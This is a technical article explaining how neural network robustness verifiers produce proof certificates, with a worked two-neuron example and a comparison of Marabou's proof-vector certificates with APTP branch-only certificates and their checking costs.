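# Proof certificate size and checking cost in neural network robustness verification

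## What a robustness certificate has to prove

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof, rather than testing, to determine whether a trained network has a given property on every input in a given set. One common property is local robustness, which requires that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. The usual example is an image classifier, whose predicted class can flip after a change to the pixels too slight for a person to see. A verifier is a program that searches for such a change. It returns either an input that violates the property or the verdict that no such input exists. Since 2022, some verifiers have supported the second result with a certificate, a record that a separate and simpler program, the checker, can confirm or reject. The size of the certificate and the time needed to check it depend heavily on how the verifier searched.

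### Networks, properties and queries

A neural network computes its output layer by layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result, b, through an activation function. Most work on certificates concerns the rectified linear unit (ReLU), whose output f is b when b is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU neuron is in its active phase when f = b and in its inactive phase when f = 0. The neuron is linear within each phase, so fixing the phase of every neuron makes the whole network linear. Verification is difficult because the phases vary with the input.

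Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define robustness around an input x̂ with two small constants, ε for the input and δ for the output:

for every x, ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ.

For a classifier, the label matters more than the exact scores. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) require f_c(x) − f_i(x) ≥ 0 for every x within distance ε of x̂ and every class i other than c, where c is the class the network assigns to x̂. If distance means the largest change to any coordinate, as in many benchmarks, the permitted inputs form a box.

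A verifier encodes the negation of the property as a query, which is satisfiable if some input in the box makes another class score higher than c. The verdict is then SAT. If no such input exists, the verdict is UNSAT and the property holds.

### Why an UNSAT verdict needs evidence

A SAT verdict comes with a violating input, so anyone can check it by running the network on that input. An UNSAT verdict means that no point in the box violates the property, and running the network on a million points without finding a violation leaves the others untested. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) knew of no verifier that could supply evidence for UNSAT verdicts when they set out to do so in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*.

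A certificate is useful because verifiers can be wrong. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer estimate that verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code, and they cite several reports of verifiers declaring a network safe when it was not. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, so a wrong UNSAT verdict is a failure of soundness. The people responsible for verifiers are also becoming less familiar with the code. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the field's annual competition in 2026, is a verifier that a team at Stony Brook University produced in two months with an AI coding assistant.

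Arithmetic is another source of error. Verifiers repeatedly manipulate large systems of equations in floating point, which keeps only a fixed number of digits, and the rounding errors can accumulate. The order of operations can also change the result. In an example from Szász and colleagues, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 comes out as 0 in double precision when the machine rounds down, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes out as 1. If a verifier rules out a violation by a very small margin, that margin may be due to rounding error.

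The best public record of how often verdicts are wrong in practice is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. It awards 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. The organisers generally do not know the right answer, so when tools disagree, the organisers accept the SAT verdict if running the network on its violating input confirms the violation, and otherwise reject it. A wrong UNSAT verdict is therefore penalised only if another tool finds a violating input.

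Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues' report on the latest edition, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), lists eight tools with incorrect results or missing counterexamples. The counts range from 1, for both CORA and the winner, α,β-CROWN, to 955 for Agate; NeuralSAT has 94. These counts are hard to interpret because they combine wrong verdicts with SAT verdicts whose violating input was absent or invalid. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a late bug in the code that writes out violating inputs, which is not a soundness problem.

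Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, scored the same runs twice, first accepting only violating inputs that broke the property exactly on replay, then allowing a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance added 433 incorrect results across five tools. Each tool lost as many accepted UNSAT verdicts as it gained errors, and no tool's SAT count changed, so all 433 were UNSAT verdicts that a violating input now contradicted. SobolBox, a sampling-based tool whose developer describes its UNSAT results as unsound, produced 382 of them. The other 51 came from NNV (19), CORA (18), NeuralSAT (12) and PyRAT (2), though NNV includes one method that offers only probabilistic guarantees.

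Those 51 are borderline cases rather than clear errors. A tolerance slightly enlarges the set of violations, so an UNSAT verdict can be right for the exact property but wrong for the relaxed one. Ladner and colleagues give this as their reason for changing the rule in 2026. Under the new rule, an input that breaks the property only within a tolerance still earns points, but it no longer counts against another tool's UNSAT verdict. Replay has limits too, since in 2025 the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another.

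Benchmarks with known answers help expose bugs. In SoundnessBench, every query has a violating input that standard attacks struggle to find, so an UNSAT verdict probably means the verifier is faulty. Such tests give some evidence of a tool's general reliability, but they cannot establish that its next verdict on a new network is correct, which is the purpose of a certificate. VNN-COMP's organisers do not yet ask for certificates, but they named them as a longer-term goal in 2025 and again in 2026.

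A certificate describes the network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network runs in floating point on particular hardware. Even a perfect certificate therefore guards only against mistakes in the verifier's reasoning about the real-valued network, and the deployed network may still behave differently. Szász and colleagues misled every verifier they tested by building networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly.

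### Branch and bound on a small network

Isac and colleagues illustrate their method on a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, two ReLU neurons in a row and one output:

b1 = x1 − x2, f1 = ReLU(b1), b2 = −2·f1, f2 = ReLU(b2), y = f2.

The inputs range over x1 in [2, 3] and x2 in [−1, 1], and the query is whether any of these inputs puts y in [0.25, 0.5]. Like a robustness query, it has a box of inputs and a forbidden region of outputs. The point x1 = 2, x2 = 0 gives b1 = 2, f1 = 2, b2 = −4 and y = 0, so it is not a violation, but other points in the box could be.

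Suppose the verifier starts with valid but loose bounds on the inner values: b1 in [−4, 4], f1 in [0, 4] and b2 in [−8, 8]. Both neurons are then unstable, meaning their known bounds allow either phase. (The original example has b1 in [−0.5, 0.5], which conflicts with x1 − x2 being at least 1, so no search would be needed.)

The verifier's basic tool is linear programming. A linear programme (LP) is a set of linear equations and inequalities, usually with a linear quantity to maximise, but here the verifier only needs to know whether any assignment satisfies them all. Solvers can determine this efficiently even for large systems. The two ReLU equations are not linear, so the verifier sets them aside and gives the solver the rest. The solver finds the assignment x1 = 2, x2 = 1, b1 = 1, f1 = 0, b2 = 0 and f2 = y = 0.25. This is not a real violation, because ReLU(1) is 1, not 0, and ReLU(0)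 is 0, not 0.25, so the query is still undecided.

The verifier then splits the problem into two cases, one for each phase of the first neuron. The inactive case adds b1 ≤ 0 and f1 = 0, and the solver refutes it immediately. The active case adds b1 ≥ 0 and f1 = b1 and still has solutions, such as x1 = 2, x2 = 1, b1 = f1 = 1, b2 = −2 and f2 = y = 0.25. This assignment satisfies the first ReLU but not the second, since ReLU(−2) is 0 but f2 is 0.25. The verifier then splits the active case on the second neuron, and the solver refutes both resulting cases.

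The result is a proof tree. Its root is the original query, each inner node is a split, and each leaf is a set of constraints with no solution:

| Leaf | Constraints from the splits | Why it is impossible | Phase combinations covered (first, second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron inactive | b1 ≤ 0, f1 = 0 | b1 = x1 − x2 is at least 2 − 1 = 1 | inactive, inactive; inactive, active |
| First active, second inactive | b1 ≥ 0, f1 = b1; b2 ≤ 0, f2 = 0 | y = f2 = 0, but the query needs y ≥ 0.25 | active, inactive |
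| Both active | b1 ≥ 0, f1 = b1; b2 ≥ 0, f2 = b2 | b2 = −2·x1 + 2·x2 is at most −4 + 2 = −2 | active, active |

Two neurons with two phases each have four combinations, and the three leaves cover all of them. The first leaf rules out two combinations because its contradiction does not involve the second neuron. The two phases overlap at b = 0, but this is harmless because both give an output of zero.

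A certificate for this verdict has to prove that each leaf is impossible and that the leaves together cover every combination. A missing leaf would be as serious as one wrongly declared impossible, because a violating input could lie in either.

Larger verifiers follow the same loop, called branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of open branches, takes one, and tries to bound the network's output tightly enough to exclude a violation. If it succeeds, the branch becomes a leaf. Otherwise, the verifier splits the branch on another neuron and adds both halves to the list. When the list is empty, the verifier returns UNSAT. Many verifiers compute bounds with methods that are faster but cruder than an LP solver, and according to Ladner and colleagues, the best performers in 2026 combined branch and bound with bound calculations on graphics processors.

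### What a certificate costs

The same query can have very different proof trees. A verifier that first computed bounds on b1 from the input box would get [1, 4]. The first neuron would then be active throughout, b2 would lie in [−8, −2], the second neuron would be inactive throughout, and y would be 0. With these tighter starting bounds and no other change, the proof needs no splits and its tree is a single leaf.

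Another way to get a single leaf is to leave the phases open inside it. A mixed-integer linear programme, or MILP, is an LP in which some variables must take whole-number values. A variable restricted to 0 or 1 can represent a neuron's phase, so a single MILP can express the whole toy query, including its ReLUs. The MILP solver still has to explore the choices between phases internally, and MILP is NP-hard in general, so counting leaves alone would understate the computation behind this proof.

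The time needed to check a certificate therefore depends on the number of leaves, the difficulty of the problem left at each one, the amount of data the certificate stores, and how the checker organises its work. One design stores a proof vector (a list of multipliers that combines the constraints into an evident contradiction) for every leaf. Another, the APTP format, stores only the phases fixed on the way to each leaf, so the checker has to solve the problem there.

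Whatever the certificate design, some UNSAT queries probably have no certificate that is both short and quick to check. A network with n unstable neurons has up to 2^n phase combinations, which is 4 for the toy network and more than a billion for 30 neurons. The networks in ACAS Xu, a long-standing benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance, have 300 neurons each. As Isac and colleagues note, verification is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with simple bounds on inputs and outputs, so every known algorithm takes exponential time on some queries. One VNN-COMP benchmark encodes logical formulas as small ReLU networks, so an UNSAT verdict amounts to a proof that the formula has no solution. If every UNSAT query had a short certificate that was quick to check, the classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

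To stay far from that limit in practice, verifiers tighten bounds as they run and choose carefully which neuron to split, so many neurons never need splitting.

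## Certificates that store the arithmetic for every leaf

When a certificate stores a proof vector for every leaf, the checker only has to compute a weighted sum of the leaf's equations, using the vector's entries as the weights. Isac and colleagues introduced this design in 2022 by building it into Marabou, a verifier with its own linear programming solver.

### Farkas' lemma at a leaf

After the splits, each leaf has a set of linear equations and lower and upper bounds on every variable. The refutation leaves out any ReLU whose phase is still undecided. Leaving out a constraint can only add solutions, so if the linear part has no solution, the leaf has none either.

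Marabou writes the equations as A·V = 0. V lists the n variables, which are the inputs, the values before and after each ReLU, and the outputs. The matrix A, called the tableau, has one row for each of the m equations and one column for each variable. If an equation has a constant term, Marabou adds a variable whose two bounds fix it to the right value. The lists l and u hold the variables' lower and upper bounds, so l ≤ V ≤ u.

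Farkas' lemma is a classical result about systems of linear constraints. In the version that Isac and colleagues use, exactly one of these statements is true:

- Some V satisfies both A·V = 0 and l ≤ V ≤ u.
- Some vector w of m numbers makes w·A·V negative for every V with l ≤ V ≤ u.

They cannot both be true, because a solution V would make A·V zero, and therefore w·A·V zero, which is not negative. The lemma's main claim is that a suitable w exists whenever the constraints have no solution.

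Testing a given w takes only multiplication and addition. The product w·A gives one coefficient c_j for each variable, and the largest possible value of the weighted sum is

(sum of c_j·u_j over all positive c_j) + (sum of c_j·l_j over all negative c_j).

This step needs no optimisation, because each variable can take its own bound independently of the others. If the result is negative, w refutes the leaf.

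In the toy network from the previous section, the equations before any split are

e1: x1 − x2 − b1 = 0
e2: −2·f1 − b2 = 0
e3: f2 − y = 0.

At the leaf where the first neuron is inactive, the split adds b1 ≤ 0. The proof vector (−1, 0, 0) combines the equations into −x1 + x2 + b1 = 0. Since x1 is at least 2, x2 is at most 1 and b1 is at most 0, the left-hand side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1, so it cannot equal 0.

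At the leaf where both neurons are active, the splits add b2 ≥ 0 and two equations, e4: b1 − f1 = 0 and e5: b2 − f2 = 0. The proof vector is (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0). In the sum −2·e1 + e2 − 2·e4, the terms in b1 and f1 cancel, leaving −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 = 0. The left-hand side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so there is again no solution.

The remaining leaf needs no vector, because two bounds on f2 conflict directly. In such cases the certificate just names the variable.

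### How the verifier obtains the vector

Marabou gets w as a by-product of solving the leaf. Its solver uses the simplex algorithm, which repeatedly rewrites the equations to express some variables in terms of the others. Each rewrite only rescales equations and adds multiples of one to another, so every resulting row is a weighted sum of the original rows.

Simplex rules out a leaf when a variable violates one of its bounds and no other variable in its row can move to correct it. With both toy neurons active, the solver reaches the row b2 = −2·x1 + 2·x2 with x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, so b2 = −2. To raise b2 to 0, the solver would have to lower x1 or raise x2, but x1 is already at its lower bound and x2 at its upper bound. The proof vector, (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0), contains the weights that combine the original equations into this row.

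Recovering the weights takes little computation. If the last m columns of the original tableau form an identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), those columns record the row operations, so the last m entries of any later row are its weights.

A verifier may tighten bounds thousands of times in one run. Storing a proof for each tightening would use a lot of memory, and many of the tightened bounds are not used in the final contradiction. Isac and colleagues instead store two vectors per variable, one to justify its current lower bound and one to justify its current upper bound. When a bound improves, the verifier overwrites the corresponding vector. The new vector is the weights of the equation just used, plus suitable multiples of the vectors that justify the bounds used in that step. Memory use therefore stays proportional to n·m regardless of the number of tightenings.

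With both toy neurons active, the updates run as follows:

| Step | New bound | Vector that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| e1 with x1 ≥ 2 and x2 ≤ 1 | b1 ≥ 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| e4 with b1 ≥ 1 | f1 ≥ 1 | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| e2 with f1 ≥ 1 | b2 ≤ −2 | (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) |

The last bound conflicts with b2 ≥ 0, and subtracting the vector for the lower bound (all zeros, since the split imposed that bound directly) from the vector for the upper bound gives the same w as before. Each vector refers only to bounds from the query or a split, so the checker does not need the intermediate steps. However, the vectors tend to have few zero entries, because a bound that depends on many equations usually has a nonzero weight for each of them.

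After a split, the child node inherits its parent's vectors, which remain correct because a split only tightens bounds. The vectors for the bounds that the split imposes are reset to zero.

### What a lemma adds

Some bound tightenings depend on the ReLU itself, and no weighted sum of equations can justify them. Suppose f = ReLU(b) and both b and f are at most 7. If the verifier finds that f is at most 5, b must also be at most 5, since b never exceeds f. No equation connects b to f until a split fixes the neuron's phase, so the certificate has to record this step separately, as a lemma.

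Isac and colleagues allow five rules:

- A positive lower bound on f also holds for b.
- A positive lower bound on b also holds for f.
- Any upper bound on f also holds for b.
- A positive upper bound on b also holds for f.
- If b is at most 0, then f is at most 0.

*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024, preprint) describes how a lemma is stored. Each lemma contains the bound that triggers the rule and the bound that follows from it, both recorded as a variable, a direction (upper or lower) and a value. It also contains a proof vector for the triggering bound. The new bound then applies at the lemma's node and everywhere below it in the tree.

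The single-leaf proof of the toy query depends on two lemmas. At the root, e1 gives b1 ≥ 1 with the vector (1, 0, 0), and the first lemma derives f1 ≥ 1 from this bound. Then e2 gives b2 ≤ −2 with the vector (0, 1, 0), and the second lemma derives f2 ≤ 0, which conflicts with the query. The certificate is hardly smaller than the three-leaf certificate because both contain two proof vectors, which in the single-leaf proof are one for each lemma.

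### The checker's work

The checker first confirms that the root of the tree matches the query. It then walks the tree depth first, updating the bounds and equations. At each split, it confirms that the two children are the two phases of a ReLU in the query, so a certificate with a missing branch fails. For each lemma, it recomputes the triggering bound from the vector and confirms that one of the permitted rules applies. At each leaf, it computes w·A, substitutes the bounds and accepts the leaf if the result is negative.

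Checking involves no search, so the checker does not choose splits, run simplex or select bounds to tighten. It also does no division, which removes one source of numerical instability. If a check fails, the checker can report which leaf caused the failure.

In the original design, fixing a neuron as active adds the equation f = b, so the tableau grows along the path. A later version gives each ReLU an extra variable equal to f − b, which is never negative, and fixes the neuron as active by setting this variable's upper bound to 0. Splits then change only bounds, so every leaf uses the same tableau.

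### Size and checking time

The size of such a certificate follows from its structure. Suppose the tree has L leaves and K lemmas, and the tableau has m rows. If the certificate writes out every entry of every vector, it contains about

(L + K)·m

numbers. The other parts are small by comparison. A binary tree with L leaves has L − 1 splits, each of which takes a few numbers, and the certificate stores the tableau and the initial bounds only once. A leaf with a direct conflict between two bounds stores a name rather than a vector, so the formula slightly overstates the total.

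Many entries of a proof vector can be zero. A sparse format stores only the nonzero entries and their positions, so the size depends on the total number of nonzero entries rather than on m. For each nonzero entry, the checker multiplies one row of A by that entry and adds the result to a running sum, so checking time is proportional to the number of nonzero entries in the rows it uses. A checker that also multiplies the zeros does about m·n multiplications per vector, or (L + K)·m·n in total.

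Someone with the certificate can use these formulas to count the checker's operations before running it, which is not possible for a checker that has to solve an LP at each leaf. The verifier's search affects this count because a split that creates another leaf adds a vector, and so does a lemma that avoids the split.

### The first measurements

Isac and colleagues tested the design on 180 queries, which paired 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks with four properties. Marabou returned UNSAT on 113 of them. Those 113 proof trees had more than 1.46 million leaves, an average of about 13,000 each. They did not report certificate sizes, but if there is one row for each of a network's 300 neurons and each number takes 8 bytes, 13,000 dense vectors would take roughly 31 megabytes, before counting any lemmas.

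Producing the certificates added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average. The low figure makes sense because simplex has already done most of the arithmetic. However, the team switched off the bound-tightening methods they had not yet adapted to produce proofs. Marabou might have run faster with those methods on, so certification could add more than 5.7% to its best running time. Preprocessing stayed on but ran before proof production began, so the certificates contain no evidence for the bounds it derived, and checking them would not reveal a bug in that step.

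Checking took much longer than producing the proof. The paper describes checking time as shorter than solving time "by a factor of 66.5% on average", which could mean that checking took about a third or about two thirds as long as solving. Either way, it was a substantial part of the total time.

The checker rejected 77 leaves, or about one in 19,000. These leaves were spread over 16 of the 113 queries, and a certificate is complete only if every leaf passes, so about 14% of the UNSAT verdicts lacked a full proof. Most of the 16 queries had only a few rejected leaves, but one had many. The team tentatively attributes those to numerical difficulties in the query, such as very small coefficients.

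The team passed the 77 leaves to cvc5 to find out whether the verdicts were wrong or only the vectors. cvc5 is an SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas containing arithmetic, and such solvers typically avoid rounding errors. It showed that every leaf was impossible, in less than 20 seconds each, so all 77 verdicts were right. SMT solvers do badly on whole networks, but the splits have made the problem much simpler by the time the search reaches a leaf. If the SMT solver can also produce proofs, its proof can replace the faulty vector in the certificate. Even at 20 seconds per leaf, repairing all 77 would take less than half an hour, which is a short time for 113 queries.

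### How few multipliers are enough

Cost depends on the number of nonzero entries in a refutation, and *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) derives an upper limit on that number for constraints written as inequalities. Let G·v ≤ h stand for p inequalities in d variables. A refutation is a list y of p nonnegative multipliers such that y·G = 0 and y·h < 0. Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results cancels every variable and leaves the false claim that 0 is at most a negative number. If the inequalities have no solution, some refutation has at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers, however large p is.

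The proof also shows how to find one. Scaling y does not affect whether it works, so its entries can be made to sum to 1. The candidates then satisfy d + 1 equations, one for each variable that has to cancel and one for the sum. Minimising y·h over these candidates is an LP, and an LP of this kind has an optimal solution with no more nonzero entries than equations, so at most d + 1 here.

One of Gokavarapu's examples has d = 2 and uses the inequalities z1 ≤ 1/8, z2 ≤ 1/8 and z1 + z2 ≥ 1/3. Adding them with a multiplier of 1 on each gives 0 ≤ 1/8 + 1/8 − 1/3 = −1/12, a contradiction. Any two of the inequalities can be satisfied together, so all three are needed, and the limit of d + 1 cannot be lowered in general.

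Here d is the number of variables in the inequalities, not just the number of network inputs. If the system has one variable for the value before each ReLU and another for the value after it, d is more than 600 for a network with 300 ReLUs, even if the network has only a handful of inputs.

This result is less useful for Marabou's certificates than it seems. The d + 1 multipliers include one for every bound that the refutation uses, while w contains only the weights on the equations, and the checker works out the rest from the signs of the coefficients. The toy leaf with both neurons active has seven variables, so the limit is eight multipliers. Its refutation uses six: three for the nonzero entries of w and three for bounds. But w has only five entries in total. A network's tableau normally has fewer rows than columns, so w is shorter than d + 1 even when it is completely dense. The limit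 matters more for verifiers that add many extra inequalities during the search, because it stops the refutation at each leaf from growing with them.

Gokavarapu also proposes a standard form for storing the multipliers, which are rational numbers. Multiplying them by a common denominator gives integers, and dividing these by their greatest common divisor makes them as small as possible. The certificate lists only the nonzero ones. The theorem limits how many numbers there are but not how many digits each one has, and exact fractions can become long. Finding a sparse refutation may also mean solving another LP at each leaf. The paper contains proofs and small worked examples but no implementation or measurements, so it is unknown how much space the method would save on certificates from real verifiers.

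### An exact checker with a proof of its own

Isac and colleagues' checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could make it accept a bad vector or reject a good one. The program itself also has no proof of correctness. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues address both problems in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Because Imandra combines a programming language with a theorem prover, the code they proved correct is also the code that runs. Imandra also supports real arithmetic of unlimited precision, which removes rounding errors.

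Their main theorem is that if the checker accepts a tree, the query has no solution. The proof works upwards from the leaves. At a leaf, it needs only the easy half of Farkas' lemma, that a valid vector rules out a solution. The verifier also relies on the harder half, that such a vector always exists when there is no solution, but the checker doesn't. At a split, any solution of the parent would also be a solution of at least one child, so if neither child has a solution, the parent has none.

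To make the leaf argument easier to automate, the checker rewrites each refutation as a sum of polynomials. It takes the weighted equation and adds a suitable multiple of each bound, so that every variable cancels. For the toy leaf with both neurons active, this gives

(−2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2) + 2·(x1 − 2) + 2·(1 − x2) + b2 = −2.

A solution would make the first bracket zero and all the other terms zero or more, so their sum could not be −2.

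The theorem applies to queries already expressed as a tableau, bounds and a list of ReLUs. Users still have to trust Imandra itself and the translation of the original network and property into that form. The team lists extending the proof towards the translation step as future work.

These stronger guarantees make checking much slower, partly because the checker stores vectors as ordinary lists. Lists suit proofs by induction but are inefficient to compute with. The program has to step through 99 entries to reach the hundredth, and it stores every zero. The alternative, a sparse vector held in a search tree, skips the zeros but is harder to reason about.

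Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, compared the two on an earlier version of the checker, before they had a full proof of its correctness. They used five ACAS Xu queries and ran each one twice, first taking the lemmas on trust and then checking them. The times are in seconds:

| Network and property | C++, lemmas checked | Lists, lemmas trusted | Lists, lemmas checked | Sparse, lemmas trusted | Sparse, lemmas checked |
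|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(2,9), 3 | 5.1 | 167 | 878 | 15 | 4,785 |
| N(2,9), 4 | 5.7 | 207 | 1,020 | 11 | 8,818 |
| N(3,7), 3 | 10.6 | 300 | 1,494 | 25 | 1,639 |
| N(5,7), 3 | 2.6 | 58 | 311 | 50 | 12,276 |
| N(5,9), 3 | 15.1 | 425 | 2,210 | 31 | 6,265 |

With lists, the full check took 120 to 180 times as long as in C++, though never more than 37 minutes. Lemmas accounted for about 80% of that time on all five queries. This agrees with the team's observation that lemmas make up most of a certificate's size and checking work. It also explains why later work tries to remove lemmas that the proof does not use. Trusting the lemmas without checking them is much faster, but the result is no longer a proof, since a false lemma would go unnoticed.

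The effect of sparse vectors is less clear. When lemmas were trusted, sparse vectors were 11 to 18 times faster than lists on four queries and slightly faster on the fifth. Both versions use exact arithmetic, so the lists alone made checking more than ten times slower on those four queries. When lemmas were checked, sparse vectors were slower on every query, in one case by a factor of almost 40. The paper's text reverses this result in one place, but its description of the best settings matches the table. Sparse storage should not make lemmas harder to check, and the team suspected inefficient code.

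The 2025 checker, which has the full correctness proof, uses lists. Desmartin and colleagues tested it on a network with 137 ReLUs that predicts vehicle collisions and on robot controllers with 32 ReLUs. Marabou produced 293 certificates for the first benchmark and 213 for the second. The evaluation kept only those smaller than 5 megabytes, which left 276 and 180. Both checkers accepted all of them. The average times per query were:

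| Benchmark | Marabou, solving | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

The paper reports that the Imandra checker took 4.56 to 4.76 times as long as Marabou took to solve the query. The Imandra checker was roughly 8,000 times slower than the C++ checker on the first benchmark and 900 times slower on the second. The team attributes the slowness to exact arithmetic and lists but did not measure their effects separately. They also suggest that Imandra's time may be proportional to Marabou's solving time. The averages would fit a large fixed overhead per certificate just as well, because Imandra took about the same time on both benchmarks even though the C++ checker needed ten times longer on the second.

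I would not expect these times to carry over to larger problems.

The team excluded the largest certificates from the evaluation and switched off Marabou's ReLU lemmas, which it describes as key to scaling up. The Imandra checker can process these lemmas, but its correctness proof does not yet cover them. Without them, the verifier has to split in some cases that a lemma would have settled, as in the toy query. For now, using the fully verified checker means a weaker search as well as slower checking.

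## Certificates that store only the branches

A certificate like Marabou's can cover only the techniques that someone has adapted to its proof rules, and its many stored lemmas make it large. To shrink it, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, remove lemmas that the proof does not need.

Duong and colleagues avoid both problems by leaving out the arithmetic. Their format, the activation pattern tree proof (APTP), records only the phases that the verifier fixed on the way to each leaf, so the checker must prove that each leaf is impossible.

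### The file format

An APTP file declares the variables, states the query and lists the leaves. For the toy network from the first section, the whole certificate is:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-pwl N_1 ReLU)
(declare-pwl N_2 ReLU)
(assert (>= X_0 2.0))
(assert (<= X_0 3.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 0.25))
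(assert (<= Y_0 0.5))
(assert (or
  (and (< N_1 0))
  (and (>= N_1 0) (< N_2 0))
  (and (>= N_1 0) (>= N_2 0))))
```

X_0 and X_1 are the inputs x1 and x2, and Y_0 is the output y. N_1 and N_2 are b1 and b2, the values before each ReLU. So (< N_1 0) means the first neuron is inactive, and (>= N_1 0) means it is active. The two assertions about Y_0 describe the outputs that would violate the property. The last assertion is the proof tree, with one "and" line for each leaf.

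The file contains no multipliers and no network weights, so it does not include the equation b1 = x1 − x2. The checker reads the weights from the network's own file, which is in the standard ONNX format.

Verifiers need few changes to write such a certificate. During branch and bound, a verifier already keeps a list of the phases chosen so far on each open branch, and when it refutes a branch, it copies that list into the file. It can do this whatever method it used to refute the branch. A verifier that calculates bounds on a graphics processor has no simplex row to take a proof vector from, but it still has the list of phases. Duong and colleagues added APTP output to α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

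A leaf d splits deep is stored as d phases, so the toy certificate holds 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 phases. A balanced tree with L leaves needs about L·log2(L) phases. The average ACAS Xu tree in Isac and colleagues' first experiment had about 13,000 leaves, and its dense proof vectors would take roughly 31 megabytes. If that tree were balanced, each leaf would be 13 or 14 splits deep. A phase such as (>= N_123 0) takes about 13 characters, so the list of leaves would take a little over 2 megabytes even as plain text. A lopsided tree with the same number of leaves would take more, because its leaves are deeper on average.

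The list repeats any phases that neighbouring leaves share. Storing each split once would save space, but Duong and colleagues wanted the leaves written out separately so that processors could easily check them in parallel.

### The core checker

The checker, APTPchecker, takes the network, the property and the certificate. It first confirms that the leaves form a complete tree, in which every split has both of its children. The list of leaves is enough for this test. One way is to find a neuron that appears on every line, divide the lines by that neuron's phase, and repeat within each group until every group is a single line with no phases left. If a group is empty or its lines share no neuron, the tree is incomplete. In the toy certificate, N_1 appears on all three lines. One line has it inactive and fixes nothing else, while the other two have it active and differ on N_2.

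Duong and colleagues' example has four ReLUs and four leaves, which fix one, two, three and three phases. The leaves cover 8, 4, 2 and 2 phase combinations, which together make up all 16.

The checker next builds a MILP that describes the network, the permitted inputs and the forbidden outputs. For a ReLU with input b and output f, the model uses bounds l ≤ b ≤ u and a variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive:

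- f ≥ b
- f ≥ 0
- f ≤ a·u
- f ≤ b − l·(1 − a)
- a is 0 or 1.

The two values of a correspond to the two phases of a ReLU. When a = 1, the fourth line becomes f ≤ b, so f = b because f ≥ b, and b ≥ 0 because f ≥ 0. When a = 0, the third line becomes f ≤ 0, so f = 0 because f ≥ 0, and b ≤ 0 because f ≥ b.

For each leaf, the checker sets a for every neuron on that leaf's line and passes the model to Gurobi, a commercial solver for LPs and MILPs. If Gurobi finds that the constraints have no solution, the leaf passes. If Gurobi finds a solution, the checker stops and returns "uncertified". It returns "certified" once every leaf has passed.

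In the toy leaf with both neurons active (a1 = a2 = 1), the model requires f1 = b1 ≥ 1, so b2 = −2·f1 is at most −2. It also requires 0 ≤ f2 ≤ b2, which is impossible. Marabou's certificate records this argument in the proof vector (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0), whereas with APTP, Gurobi has to find it again.

A rejected leaf is more informative here than in Marabou's design. In Marabou, a leaf may be rejected only because its proof vector is bad, which is why Isac and colleagues had to send their 77 rejected leaves to another solver. Here, the MILP describes the network exactly, so, rounding errors aside, any solution to it includes a real violating input, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it.

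### Leaves with undecided phases

A leaf problem is an LP only if every neuron's phase is settled by the splits or by the neuron's bounds. Duong and colleagues measured several hundred unstable neurons per leaf problem on average, and each one adds a variable that must be 0 or 1, which makes the problem a MILP. They nevertheless argue that their checker is sound and complete because each leaf reduces to a "simple LP" that captures the network exactly. The checker is still sound, because the encoding is exact for undecided neurons too, but solving the leaf takes more computation.

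Some MILPs are still easy to solve. The toy leaf (< N_1 0) does not fix the state of the second neuron, so a2 can be 0 or 1. A MILP solver usually starts with the LP relaxation, in which a2 can take any value from 0 to 1. Relaxing the variable only adds solutions, so if the relaxation has none, neither does the MILP. At this leaf, the relaxation requires both f1 ≥ b1 ≥ 1 and f1 ≤ 0, which is impossible, so the solver can refute the leaf without trying either value of a2.

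The relaxation is not always enough to rule out false solutions. For example, a certificate for the toy query could have a single leaf and fix no phases. If the checker uses the loose bounds b1 in [−4, 4] and b2 in [−8, 8], the relaxation allows the same false solution that made the verifier split on the second neuron, with b2 = −2 and y = 0.25, when a1 = 1 and a2 = 0.25. To rule it out, the checker's solver has to repeat that case split by trying a2 = 0, which forces y to be 0, and then a2 = 1, which forces f2 to be at most −2.

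Checking a single-leaf certificate of this kind means verifying the network from scratch with Gurobi. Each split in a larger certificate removes some of that search but adds another leaf for Gurobi to solve.

The size of an APTP file therefore poorly predicts how long it takes to check. By contrast, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time to check stored multipliers grows only linearly with the size of the data, even in exact arithmetic.

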